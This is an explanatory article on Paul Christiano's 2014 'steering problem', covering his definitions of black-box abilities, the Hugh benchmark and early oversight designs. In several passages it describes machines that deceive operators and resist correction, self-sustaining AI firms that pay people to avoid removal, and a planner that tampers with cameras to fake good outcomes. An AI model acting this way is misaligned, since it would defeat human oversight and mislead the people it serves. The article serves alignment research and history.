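# The steering problem: Paul Christiano's 2014–2015 framing of AI control

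## Where the question came from

The steering problem is a question in AI safety research that Paul Christiano posed in 2014. He imagined that engineers had built machines with human-level mental abilities, but that nobody knew how the machines worked inside. He asked whether a programmer could use those abilities to write a program as useful as a human who has the same abilities and wants to help. People usually use "building AI" to mean both making a machine capable and getting a capable machine to do what its users need. Most AI researchers worked on the first task, and Christiano wanted some of them to start on the second before such machines existed.

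Christiano was a graduate student at the time. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), notes the grant-maker took while looking into risks from AI, describes him as a PhD student in the Theory of Computing Group at Berkeley. According to the podcast AXRP (2021), he completed a doctorate in learning theory (the mathematics of what a program can learn from data) in 2017, then worked at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center. The steering problem reflects this background, because it takes a form common in the theory of computing, where researchers assume a component that solves one problem and then ask what else it would let them solve.

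In the same interview, Christiano accepted a comparison between an AI system with the wrong goals and a bad employee. He thought the difference was in number, since a society might come to have ten such employees for every human.

### The field in 2014

Few people worked on questions like this one. Christiano set it out in full in *The steering problem*, which can now be read on Arbital, a former wiki for explaining difficult subjects. He guessed that there was a thousand to ten thousand times as much basic AI research as research directly relevant to his question. He also thought that nobody would probably reproduce human abilities in the next few decades, though he called the field too young for confident predictions.

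The shared reference was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, about machines that outdo the best human minds in practically every field and the difficulty of controlling them. The most developed research plan came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) relied on Bostrom for the claim that almost any goal gives a powerful machine reasons to gather resources, deceive its operators and resist correction. They divided the task of avoiding this into three challenges. Reliable agent design means building a machine that dependably pursues the goals its makers give it. Error tolerance means building one that helps its programmers improve it, since early versions will contain mistakes. Value specification means stating beneficial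 goals, or a way of learning them, precisely enough for a machine to pursue. They called a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals "aligned", a word Christiano later defined differently.

Most of the questions that Soares and Fallenstein thought were ready to work on fell under reliability, and they were abstract. One of them, "Vingean reflection", concerns how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself. They defended such topics by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution, a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers could use the description to understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares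 and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence before anyone built a machine that had it.

Christiano's question takes much of its vocabulary from machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. In supervised learning, the data include the right answers. For example, a program receives ten thousand photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog", adjusts itself until its guesses match the labels, and then classifies new photographs. In reinforcement learning, the program acts without being given right answers, receives a numerical reward from time to time, and adjusts itself to collect more. A program learning *Super Mario Bros.* tries combinations of buttons and comes to favour the ones that raise its score.

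Value specification concerns what the score should be. A video game's designers have already settled that. For "make the people in this house happy", someone has to define happiness as a quantity that a program can compute. A count of smiles is easy to compute but clearly the wrong quantity. Taylor et al. (2016), a later MIRI agenda focused on machine learning, described the task as making it easier to express intended goals as objective functions, which are formulas whose value a machine tries to maximize.

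### An argument in October 2013

People had already disagreed about smiles. On 27 October 2013, two members of MIRI, research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky and executive director Luke Muehlhauser, met three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements the following January. Steinhardt drafted the list, Yudkowsky thought the draft expressed several of his views badly, and the published version included Yudkowsky's replies beside Steinhardt's statements.

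MIRI (2014) released the edited transcript with the list. The transcript opens with Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often called MIRI's work "a bad strategy". He then admitted that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy and can do so only by making them smile. Its programmers watch it succeed ten thousand times. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, and fills its surroundings with them. In his account, the programmers, rather than the machine, made the mistake of assuming that good behaviour under the old conditions showed them what they had built. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because a machine able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what moves people, and it seemed odd to them that its goal would be so brittle.

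The example reflected a disagreement about method. Steinhardt thought statistical approaches could be very robust and doubted that logical ones would ever scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees as long as conditions stayed the same. After a thousand successful draws from a barrel whose contents do not change, he would happily bet on the next draw. But he expected a superintelligent machine to operate under conditions that none of the earlier trials had sampled.

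They also differed over whether ordinary research would solve value specification along the way. Steinhardt pointed to programs that watch a person drive and infer the driver's goals, such as that smooth road is good, slippery road is worse and leaving the road is very bad. Yudkowsky asked whether the program was given those types of road in advance. It was, so he thought the hard part remained unsolved. He argued that a machine can notice and correct a false belief because its predictions fail, but it gets no such feedback when it acquires a slightly wrong value. Steinhardt partly agreed. He expected a capable AI to form the relevant concepts anyway, if only to predict people, and thought the difficulty was connecting those concepts to what the machine does.

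Two other exchanges are closer to the steering problem. One was about how well defined a problem must be before outsiders can work on it. Steinhardt and Amodei thought academics needed only a plain English description, since they know how to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that, and thought MIRI would have to refine a problem until it was 50 or 80 per cent solved before giving it to anyone.

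The other concerned the order of work. Steinhardt was not convinced that designers had to build safety in from the ground up, and at one point he suggested treating some components as black boxes without trusting their output. Yudkowsky was comfortable with this for narrow components. If a component produces proofs that others can check, it hardly matters where the proofs come from. He was much more pessimistic about whole systems. He said he did not know what technique could take "some kind of powerful cognitive engine, built of arbitrary stuff" and get a safe AI out of it, and that hoping for one seemed too optimistic. Christiano would later look for a technique very close to this.

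Christiano was not one of the five, but Karnofsky asked what he was working on. Muehlhauser answered that Christiano was extending the "probabilistic metamathematics" that had come out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012. Roughly, this was a way for a formal system to assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Karnofsky then asked whether this kind of work was likely to help directly in getting good outcomes from AI.

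### The complaint

Christiano introduced his question to other researchers in a short post, *The steering problem*, which begins by criticizing how they chose their topics. He wrote that work on AI safety starts from something broad and vague, such as how to make an AI do good things, and moves rather quickly to something narrow and precise, such as what kind of reasoning process trusts itself. He agreed that precision helps progress, but objected that "in narrowing the problem too far we do most of the work", and that most of the opportunities for error also lie in that step.

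His own two examples show how much that step assumes. To get from "do good things" to "trust itself", a researcher has to suppose, more or less, that the dangerous machine will be a fairly formal reasoner, that it will rewrite itself or build successors, and that the danger lies in what one version can conclude about the next. Each supposition may be right, but none gets as much scrutiny as the eventual theorem, and if one is wrong, even a flawless proof will answer a question that didn't need answering.

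Christiano's example, a reasoning process that trusts itself, is closely related to Vingean reflection and not far from his own work in metamathematics. His complaint may have been partly directed at himself, though he did not say so. It was clearly directed at the people concerned, since he posted it on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site that MIRI had helped to build for discussion of its technical agenda. According to the forum's later announcement *Welcome, new contributors*, many of its early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog LessWrong.

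MIRI could reply that researchers had to narrow their focus early to do anything at all. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that aligning real systems would take a great deal of work, but argued that most of it could hardly begin before working designs existed. They therefore picked problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely leave to the machines.

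Christiano's reply, in effect, was to narrow the problem less. His question specifies what the machines can do and what the finished program has to match, but leaves open what sort of program it should be. He hoped this would help in choosing the right narrow questions later and give a better starting point for engaging other researchers. His approach falls somewhere between Yudkowsky's half-solved problems and Amodei's plain English. But assuming that abilities will arrive as black boxes also narrows the problem, and he acknowledged in the same post that the process of creating those abilities might introduce unwanted goals, which his question does not cover.

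Christiano called the larger subject "AI control". Between 2014 and 2016 he used the phrase to mean getting AI systems to do what we want to the best of their abilities, but today it usually means research on restraining systems that may be untrustworthy. If a program writes software for a bank, for example, someone working on AI control in Christiano's sense asks how to make it put its full skill into the code the bank needs. A researcher working on AI control in the current sense assumes that the program might be planting flaws on purpose, and looks for checks that would keep the bank safe even then. From here on, the phrase has Christiano's meaning.

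### Dating the text

The date of the original document comes from Christiano himself. On 13 November 2018 he posted an abridged version, *The Steering Problem* (paulfchristiano, 2018), on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. In a closing note, he wrote that the text shortens a document "from 2014" and that later posts had superseded most of it. The month is unknown. The full document cites chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, but this is only weak evidence that it was written after the book came out, because Muehlhauser was already starting a reading group on a near-complete draft in October 2013.

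The forum post came next, since Christiano refers in it to a document he "recently" wrote. The forum was open to invited authors some time before its public launch on 18 March 2015, which MIRI announced in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). In *Welcome!*, a first notice written before the site had a name, the organizers did not expect to accept contributions from non-members until early 2015. The post is undated and could have appeared before or after the launch, though "recently" suggests it appeared not long after the document.

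The question then became a post on a blog about AI control. The index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists "The steering problem" among 41 posts and credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's Max Tegmark announced the awards on 1 July 2015 in *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015). Thirty-seven teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, with most projects due to start by September. Christiano's share was $50,000, roughly a quarter of the average.

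Christiano had applied for the grant under a different heading. In the project summary, available online as Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), he proposed to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if involved. He hoped this would combine the safety of human control with the efficiency of autonomous machines. He did not mention black boxes or a human-level benchmark. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the same institute, Kumar (2016) described him working on ways for people to evaluate advanced machines with the help of less advanced ones. Christiano wrote the question down in 2014 and received the grant for his work on human oversight in 2015, so the later date fits the research program better than the text.

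Anyone who wants to check the argument can consult two versions of the text. Arbital's copy is complete and includes Christiano's answers to objections, his survey of possible approaches, and a passage on abilities more basic than prediction or planning. The 2018 version omits all of these, although its introduction still refers to sections 3 and 4.

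## The question stated precisely

*The steering problem* asks whether, given "black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities", we can write a program "that is as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities". Christiano stated the question in a single sentence and kept the wording unchanged from 2014 to 2018. Most of the difficulty is in defining "useful".

Researchers can say exactly what it means to predict well. They can even describe a perfect predictor, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions of the next observation. A perfect planner also uses those programs to predict the reward for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest weighted average reward. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. But computing power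 is the only obstacle, and Christiano wrote that if we ignored such limits, machines could already predict, plan and reason well.

Nobody can describe usefulness in a similar way. A faster computer would not help, because a programmer would have nothing definite to tell it to compute. Christiano thought researchers might overcome the most obvious obstacles in AI and still not know how to do this. His useful human is roughly a good employee, who works without supervision, produces results that nobody has to recheck, and pursues goals that nobody has stated explicitly. Such help is most valuable where decisions are too fast, too complicated or too numerous for anyone to supervise.

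Christiano worried that machines might become very good at everything people can define but remain poor at the rest. Given a black box with human abilities, he thought, someone could probably design a company that runs itself and maximizes its own growth, because growth can be measured. If the boxes cost less than employees, such companies could displace ordinary ones. They could also make themselves hard to remove by paying people to protect them, campaigning for policy changes, or making well-crafted moral appeals for equal treatment. The world might fill with machines that build bigger factories and better widgets without promoting anything people value for its own sake. Christiano granted that programmers already had reasons to make programs useful as well as clever, but he thought their methods worked only in limited domains or for weak systems.

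### Running a conference

Christiano's example is a capable AI running an academic conference. Even if it can forecast attendance, draw up a timetable and negotiate with hotels, it still has to choose between a famous speaker who gives dull talks and an unknown one who might start an argument that people remember for years.

The organizers could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good. Attendance and cost are easy to write down, but organizers also want newcomers to meet people, popular talks not to clash, and arguments to stay on topic. Christiano thought a complete specification would take a great deal of time and might be impossible. An incomplete one would be risky with a capable planner. If the organizers asked only for high attendance at low cost, for example, the planner might book an airport hotel and use a raffle to draw people in.

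Another method is to build an AI that imitates people who have run successful conferences. A perfect imitation would do only as well as those people, however capable the AI was. A realistic imitation would do worse unless someone told the AI which features of a conference matter and why, because it might otherwise copy minor details, such as the tote bags, as carefully as the choice of speakers.

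Later in the document, Christiano identifies two more problems with imitation. If the AI predicts the organizer's decisions imperfectly, the results may be much worse than the organizer's. A model that gets 95 of 100 decisions right might still book the hall for the wrong week. The second problem is that predicting another person accurately is itself a superhuman skill. If Alice has to do whatever she thinks Bob would do, she may do worse than if she had used her own judgment, no matter how clever Bob is.

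The organizers could instead tell the AI to maximize their satisfaction. They would then have to measure satisfaction, and the AI would maximize the measurement. If attendees answer three questions at the closing dinner, serving an excellent dinner may be the easiest way to raise the score. A committee that interviewed every attendee and followed their research for two years would be harder to fool, but could cost more than the conference. Christiano compares this with delegating to a person, which is already hard but becomes much easier when that person cares about the outcome.

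In each case, the AI has plenty of ability, but the organizers lack an easy way to direct it toward what they want. Christiano used the example to show why the problem needs a definition that does not rely on a full description of a good conference. The example does not prove that there is no easy way to direct the AI, and he did not claim that it does.

### Hugh and the black boxes

Christiano sets the level of ability by picking one particular human, whom he calls Hugh. The programmer receives machines with Hugh's abilities and tries to write a program as useful as Hugh.

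The machines are black boxes, meaning the programmer knows only what goes in, what comes out and how good the output is. Each box comes with a contract, which in software engineering is a statement of what a component requires from the rest of a program and what it guarantees in return. A sorting routine's contract might be that, given any list of numbers, it returns the same numbers in ascending order. A programmer can rely on this contract without knowing how the routine sorts.

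No engineer could guarantee that a machine will answer every question correctly, so Christiano's contracts compare the machine with Hugh. For example, a question-answering box takes a statement (say, that a third party will win the next presidential election) and returns a probability. It is Hugh-level if it "never makes judgments predictably worse than Hugh's". The word "predictably" allows for bad luck, so the box can still be Hugh-level if it says 30 per cent where Hugh says 60 and Hugh turns out to be right. It fails if someone could tell beforehand that Hugh would do better on some kind of question. To keep the comparison fair, Christiano gives Hugh a reasonably powerful computer, so he can view the picture when a question comes with raw camera data.

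Christiano wrote similar contracts for a few other abilities, including learning from examples and acting to earn rewards. He chose tasks he called "AI complete", meaning that a box with human-level performance at one of them would make human-level performance possible at a very wide range of others. He also limited himself, for the time being, to tasks where performance is unambiguous. This choice builds the contrast between predicting and being useful into the problem, because the boxes do only what people can define and the program has to supply whatever else being useful requires.

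Christiano acknowledged that real AI research produces tangled sets of abilities without simple guarantees. He expected some readers to object that real abilities would be richer than his boxes and therefore easier to use. He answered that nobody could yet name an ability that would make the problem easy, short of exactly reproducing human behaviour. Even a box that ran any algorithm in a single step would not obviously be enough. Other readers might object that real abilities would be messier, so work on clean boxes would be wasted. He conceded that many solutions would not carry over and that all of them would be incomplete, but he thought it a larger leap to conclude that none of the ideas would help. Researchers could begin with strong guarantees and gradually weaken them.

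In the steering problem, the black boxes are the machine's abilities. In a later Arbital post, *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano applies "black box" to human judgment instead. There the term describes methods that define right behaviour by what people would say or do under suitable conditions, regardless of why. On this approach, a person's judgment is mistaken if they would change it after enough thought and explanation.

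### As useful as Hugh

As a standard of comparison, Christiano imagines another box, H, that either simulates Hugh or passes messages to Hugh, who is working remotely. Consulting H takes as long as consulting one of the Hugh-level boxes, and a project can use as many copies of H as its resources allow. H behaves as Hugh would in every respect, including his wish to help, whereas the Hugh-level boxes have only the abilities in their contracts. The problem is to use the Hugh-level boxes to build a program, P, that is a satisfactory replacement for H.

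His definition of a satisfactory replacement is a reduction, the standard way of comparing problems in the theory of computing. Suppose a computer can add, subtract, halve and square numbers, but cannot multiply two different numbers. A programmer can get around this with the formula

ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2.

To multiply 7 by 5, the computer squares 7, 5 and their sum, 12, to get 49, 25 and 144. It subtracts 49 and 25 from 144, which leaves 70, and halves that to get 35. Squaring is therefore as useful as multiplication, in the sense that a programmer can replace each multiplication in any program with three squarings and a little arithmetic, without knowing what the program is for.

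Christiano defines usefulness for a particular task, X, in the same way. P is as useful as Hugh for X if people can efficiently transform every project that uses H to accomplish X into a new project that uses P to accomplish X. The new project should not take much longer, use much more computation, human labour or other resources, or have significant additional side effects.

The condition can also be written with symbols. Let A be a project that accomplishes X with H, and let T(A) be the same project after people have rewritten it for P. Then for every such A,

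- T(A) accomplishes X with P, and
- cost of T(A) with P ≤ (1 + ε) × cost of A with H,

where the inequality holds separately for time, computation, human labour and so on, and ε is some small number. Side effects are harder to put on a scale, but the new project must not add significant ones. Christiano gives no value for ε. Theorists often ignore constant factors, so that a method a hundred times slower can count as equally good, but nobody hiring an assistant would be so relaxed.

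Each published version of the definition contains a slip. The 2014 text has "as useful than Hugh", which the 2018 version of *The steering problem* changes to "more useful than Hugh". The condition that follows is the same in both and only establishes that P is at least as useful as Hugh. H itself meets this condition, since replacing H with H changes nothing, but H is not more useful than itself.

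In an invented example of the test, a committee has 300 submissions and room for 40 talks. Its project uses H for 50 hours to read the submissions and draw up a list, and a committee member then spends 2 hours checking it.

If somebody replaces H with a program that takes 56 hours and produces a list the member can check in two and a half hours, machine time rises by 12 per cent and human labour by half an hour. Most committees would accept those increases, so the program passes for this project.

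Another program takes only 45 hours, but it tends to favour papers that merely look impressive, so the member has to spend 40 hours checking its work, reading many of the submissions herself. The committee gets an equally good list of talks, but the program still fails because it has multiplied the human labour by twenty, and saving five hours of machine time does not make up for that. The thorough satisfaction survey has the same defect, which becomes far more serious when a few people have to check a great many machines. A program could also match H hour for hour and still fail on side effects, for instance by sending the reviewers' confidential comments to the authors' employers.

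P has to work for every project in which H accomplishes X, not just one. Some of those projects will give H careful instructions, and others little more than "choose good talks". Such a vague instruction works with H because Hugh understands the committee's goals and wants it to succeed. People must be able to turn these vague projects into ones that work with P, without adding weeks of explanation. Christiano therefore doesn't have to define a good conference. He can leave that to the people who run the project, and require P to do as well as a helpful human would with whatever they provide.

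### Why every project?

An anonymous reader of the 2018 version found this definition too loose and asked why it mentions projects at all, arguing that P is surely as useful as H if it can also accomplish X. The reader also asked what a project is, and whether the purpose was to prevent side effects by making P work in a human way.

In his reply, Christiano said that this is how computer scientists usually compare usefulness. A way of using P does not help a person who cannot find it. For example, for any theorem that has a proof, some series of keystrokes will make a text editor display the proof, but the editor is not as useful as a mathematician, because the user would have to find the proof first. Christiano wanted a guarantee that anyone who can find a way to do X with H can also find a way to do it with P.

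He added that the guarantee is meaningless without a limit on the resources used. With no limit, the committee could "transform" its project by switching P off and reading all 300 papers itself.

The reply does not define "project". The word most naturally means everything people would do to accomplish X with the help available, including the instructions they would give. The definition allows P to reach the same result by methods no person would use, and it counts side effects as a separate drawback.

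The commenter Chantiel questioned the step from being useful for one task to being useful in general. Christiano takes this step informally, saying that a program is as useful as Hugh if it is as useful for the tasks we care most about. Chantiel imagined someone who cares a lot about music and a little about comedy. It seems odd to call an AI useful if it makes this person's music slightly better but destroys their ability to get comedy.

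The rule about side effects covers this case, because losing one's sense of humour is a significant side effect of an improvement in music. But it does not cover a program that does not affect comedy and is just bad at it. One such gap may not matter much, but thousands of them, all concerning things that are hard to define, would produce a milder version of the lopsided world that worried Christiano.

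### Can a box explain itself?

In a comment that received no reply, Hoagy asked whether a black-box version of Hugh could answer questions about the thinking behind its answers. That seemed contrary to the spirit of a black box, but self-reflection is an important part of what Hugh can do. It would also be very helpful, because a program could use it to check whether a line of reasoning served the right goal. Hoagy guessed that self-reflection was as far off for AI as any human ability, so people might have systems powerful enough for wide responsibility before those systems could reflect on themselves.

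The definitions imply different answers for H and for the boxes that P uses. H can explain itself as well as Hugh can. If a committee member asks H why it rejected a paper, H gives the answer Hugh would give, which is about as reliable as people's accounts of their own reasons usually are.

The question-answering box's contract does not require it to be able to explain how it reaches its answers. A programmer could give it the statement "your last answer depended mainly on the author's reputation", and the contract guarantees a probability that is not predictably worse than Hugh's. But Hugh has never seen the box's workings, so he would be guessing, and the box need only guess as well as he does. This makes P harder to write, because P must also replace H in projects that depend on asking H for its reasons.

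*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses a closely related difficulty. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions leading to good-looking predictions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people regardless of what was really happening. The model takes the tampering into account when it predicts the picture, but the picture does not reveal it. In the terms of 2014, the model has done everything that a contract for prediction requires, but a person would need some other way to get the information about the tampering out of it.

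### What well-motivated means

Hugh would be a poor benchmark if he used the conference to promote his friends. Christiano offers two ways to rule this out.

One way to define "well-motivated" is to rely on its ordinary sense, "motivated to help the user's project succeed". Most people could say which of two colleagues fits this description better. But it leaves part of the problem statement informal, so a theorist would have trouble using it to prove that a program was good enough.

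The alternative, which Christiano calls the easiest approach, avoids defining motivation. It requires that, for any human Hugh, a program running on Hugh-level boxes be as useful as Hugh. Suppose Maria and Tom would do equally well at every task in the contracts, but Maria wants the conference to succeed and Tom wants to promote his friends. The contracts specify only performance, so the same boxes are both Maria-level and Tom-level, and a program P built from them must match the usefulness of each. Since Maria is more useful, P must be as useful as she is, even though the requirement doesn't define good motives.

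The contracts can therefore leave out motivation. If they guaranteed that each box wanted to help, the programmer would start with much of what the program is supposed to achieve.

This approach assumes that people try hard at the tasks in the contracts. A third organizer might find test questions tedious and answer them carelessly, but work brilliantly on conferences. Boxes at her level might also be careless, while the simulation of her would be excellent, and perhaps no program using the boxes could make up the difference. It makes more sense to read "Hugh-level" as the level Hugh reaches when he tries.

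### Above and below the human level

Requiring P to match any human also means P has to improve when the boxes do. If the programmer replaces Hugh-level boxes with those of someone more capable, P should become as useful as that person. A program that imitates one fixed organizer fails this requirement because it will run the same conferences however good the boxes become.

When a system is more capable than any human, there is no H to compare it with. Christiano considered this a practical concern, since computers were already far better than people in many domains. For such cases he gave two looser conditions: the system should be working towards its owner's interests, and it should be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems that anyone could build with the same abilities. The system is then compared with a rival machine instead of a helpful person. For example, if a company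 that serves its owners' real interests is only half as effective as one that pursues only growth, the growth company may well displace it. Christiano admitted that this requirement is harder to make precise. One reason is that "nearly as effective" requires a way to compare systems that pursue different things.

Christiano keeps the same two conditions in his later restatement on Arbital, where he asks how to turn powerful AI capabilities into a system that is "both efficient and aligned with human interests". He leaves out Hugh and the reduction.

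In a comment on the 2018 version, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that someone who wants to reduce the risk of human extinction also has to argue either that AI is unlikely to be a great threat before it reaches human level, or that solutions for human-level systems will work for less capable ones too. He mostly agreed with the first claim, but did not see the argument in the post. Christiano's definition covers less capable humans, since Hugh can be anyone. It does not obviously cover a machine that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, because no human has that mixture of abilities.

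Christiano considered a different way of going below the human level, which he called scaling down. "Human-level abilities" can mean performing as well as a person at high-level tasks like answering questions, or having the more basic functions of a human brain, such as perception, intuition and motor control. He expected the steering problem to become harder as the black boxes came closer to these basic functions, because it may be difficult to build anything simple or predictable out of them. He cited humans as evidence. Someone who examined a human brain would find it very difficult to work out what its owner wanted, and some human goals are quite distant from the evolutionary pressures that produced us. A person may also ignore a task that doesn't serve their goals and pursue those goals instead. A machine made from similar parts might be just as unpredictable.

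Basic abilities are also harder to describe in a contract. Christiano suggested defining them by what a human can do in a short time. For example, a box might learn from examples as well as a human who spends 500 milliseconds on each. In half a second, a person can see that a page contains a graph but cannot judge whether the paper deserves a talk. In the invented project above, H spent 50 hours on 300 submissions, which is ten minutes, or 1,200 half-seconds, on each. A programmer working with only half-second abilities would have to decide how to combine 1,200 of them to judge a single paper, and a contract for each half-second would guarantee nothing about the final judgment.

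## What could be built from each kind of black box

Christiano's 2014 document lists four kinds of box. One answers questions, one learns from labelled examples, one acts to earn rewards, and one has unlimited computing power. On his blog he added a fifth, which makes predictions. For every box except the one with unlimited computing power, he sketched a useful program someone might build from it, and he later judged each sketch.

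### Unlimited computation

A programmer gives this box any program and immediately gets back the program's output. In *The steering problem*, Christiano calls this ability "degenerate", but notes that it is in some sense Hugh-level at every task that anyone can state precisely. For example, the box could carry out Shannon's full search of the chess tree.

The box could also run a perfect planner, but nobody has a reward function that measures how good a conference is. A programmer might try to teach the box this by having it search all possible programs for the shortest one that sorts a thousand past conferences into good and bad exactly as their organizers did. That program may have captured what makes a conference good, or only what makes organizers write cheerful reports. Either would fit the examples, and more computing power would not show which one the programmer meant. Christiano wrote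 that nobody could yet say formally what it would mean for a program to acquire the same concepts as people.

Christiano claimed only that a solution was "not immediately clear", which does not rule one out. The box would be enough if a programmer could write a precise question whose correct answer was always the right thing to do. His design for a question-answering box is an attempt to write that question.

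### A box that answers yes or no

The design appears in *Safe AI from question-answering*, where Christiano makes two assumptions. The first, a more precise version of the 2014 contract, is that however questions are drawn at random, we would not expect a person to be right more often than the box. The second is that the box understands a language at least as expressive as mathematical notation. He works with the worst case, a box that understands only mathematics, because a box that understood English would make everything easier.

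The AI acts through a long series of choices between 0 and 1, which is no real restriction, since any message can be written in binary. For each choice it asks the box which option the user would think best after considering the situation at great length. To put this into mathematics, the programmer has to do three things:

1. Define the user as a function from inputs to outputs, by giving recorded examples of the user's behaviour and a rule for learning a model from them. The rule may be far too slow to run, because the programmer needs it only as a definition.
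2. Define the long deliberation, by describing a simple simulated environment where this mathematical user can think. The user may grow smarter there, develop new sciences or simulate a whole civilization.
3. Read the user's final output, 0 or 1, as the right answer. The AI takes whichever option the box considers more probable.

Christiano proves that this makes the best possible use of the box, assuming a simplified user. After deliberating, this user rates each option's outcome between 0 and 1, then picks one of the two options at random, with probabilities that differ by the same amount as the ratings. If option 1 is rated 0.8 and option 0 is rated 0.6, the user picks option 1 with probability 0.6 and option 0 with probability 0.4.

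Now let A be this AI and B any rival. Let V(t) be the expected rating of the outcome if B makes the first t decisions and A makes the rest. At decision t, B's chance of being right exceeds A's by V(t) − V(t−1), because of how the user picks. Over T decisions these differences add up to

(V(1) − V(0)) + (V(2) − V(1)) + … + (V(T) − V(T−1)) = V(T) − V(0).

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the rating for running B throughout minus the rating for running A throughout. Suppose there are three decisions, and V goes from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.53 and finally 0.62. The differences are 0.06, −0.03 and 0.09, which add up to 0.12, an average of 0.04. On a question drawn at random from the three, B is therefore 4 percentage points more likely to be right than A. Any rival that gets better results is also better at answering the questions it encounters. Under the contract, this cannot happen if the rival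 gets its answers from a person.

The proof gives a weaker guarantee for a box that is slightly less accurate than a human. If the box is right 0.1 percentage points less often than a person, then by the same sum its losses over a thousand decisions could add up to the full difference between the best outcome and the worst.

Christiano was more worried about the deliberation, which nobody can run. Nobody can check whether the definition is reasonable, and the imagined user's experiences are nothing like ordinary life. The user might decide they are in a simulation and behave erratically. The AI would also have no training data for the questions that matter, so it would have to apply what it learned from other questions. In *The state of the steering problem*, on Arbital, he called the design "a reasonable candidate solution" but hard to test and hard to adapt to more realistic abilities.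 He thought a failure would probably mean only that the design didn't work.

### Defining the right answer

Deliberating in steps that each take a person a few days would remove part of this difficulty. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano describes a process in which a person has a few days to answer a question. The person can use a computer, run experiments, talk with friends and consult a tool that instantly answers any other question. The tool gives the answer the person would have reached after spending the same amount of time on that question, with access to the same tool.

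The definition sounds circular, but it has a standard mathematical form. Let J be a function that answers questions, and let R(Q, J) be the person's answer to question Q after a few days with access to J. Then J reflects the person's considered judgment if

J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every question Q.

J is called a fixed point if more thought with its help no longer changes any answer. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such function exists if J's answers can be random. The randomness is needed because a person could look up J's answer to the question and then give the opposite. That would change any definite answer, but not a fifty-fifty one, since its opposite is also fifty-fifty.

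Chess shows how much a person can do in a few days with such a tool. To learn whether White can win from a position, the person lists White's moves and asks J whether White wins after each one. J's answers depend on the same procedure applied one move later, and so on until checkmate. The person gets perfect answers about the whole game by handling just one move correctly.

In the same chess example, positions can repeat, so a careless person may define a position's value in terms of itself, and then any value satisfies the equation. Christiano also described a more alarming fixed point, an answer that works like a virus because anyone who reads it gives the same answer to whatever question they are working on. He thought this unlikely, and hoped that people could avoid such answers by checking each step in enormous detail.

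He also asked whether the process makes everyone wise. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction, because a four-year-old wouldn't think to ask how to approach the question. Christiano thought adults had a good chance of being past the threshold where the process works. If there is no such threshold, he argued, adults will get wrong answers too, though probably much wiser ones than they would reach unaided.

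### A box that predicts

A predictor takes a sequence of observations and predicts the next one. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano uses it to supervise machines that make too many decisions for people to check. Suppose a machine buys and sells assets, and its owner cannot write a rule that excludes every illegal, unethical or politically awkward purchase. Each time the machine needs guidance, it decides at random whether to consult a person, with a very small probability of doing so, say 0.001 per cent. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if consulted, and uses that prediction in making its decision.

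At that rate, a machine making a million decisions a day would consult its overseer about ten times. The overseer could spend half an hour on each case and finish in five hours. The machine does not have to wait for the answers, so the overseer could be a large group. Christiano's extreme example is a democracy. He argued against reducing the probability to zero because overseers who never decide anything forget how, and because the predictor needs examples. A strong predictor might need very few. It can infer from the remark "Please be careful with those boxes" that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

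Christiano argued that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that the human overseer would have made too. Yudkowsky (2015), replying to a similar claim about a machine that simulates most of its consultations, thought it true only "so long as nothing goes wrong". A person who sees one question in a hundred may answer differently from someone who has lived through all of them. The machine's information that most consultations are simulated might also change what it shows the person.

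Predicting an overseer's ordinary answers gives the machine only ordinary judgment. To get considered judgment, Christiano keeps a log of questions and answers and lets J(Q) be the predictor's guess at what would follow Q in the log. In 99 per cent of cases the machine uses the guess. In the remaining 1 per cent, it generates a random question, a person spends a few days answering it with J's help, and the answer goes into the log. If the predictions are perfect, J gives the answers the person would give with J's help, which is the definition of considered judgment.

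The method fails unless the predictions are perfect, because nearly all random questions are gibberish. A predictor could be right about 99.999 per cent of them and wrong about every question that makes sense. Also, a person who flipped 100,000 coins and found that they spelled out a sensible question about scientific method would suspect something odd and might not answer normally.

To fix this, Christiano has the predictor generate the training questions as well. Some log entries now record questions that J had to answer in real use, and these are marked so that the predictor can learn what such questions look like. When the machine needs a training question, it uses the predictor to generate a typical one. If the predictions are good, the training questions match those in real use.

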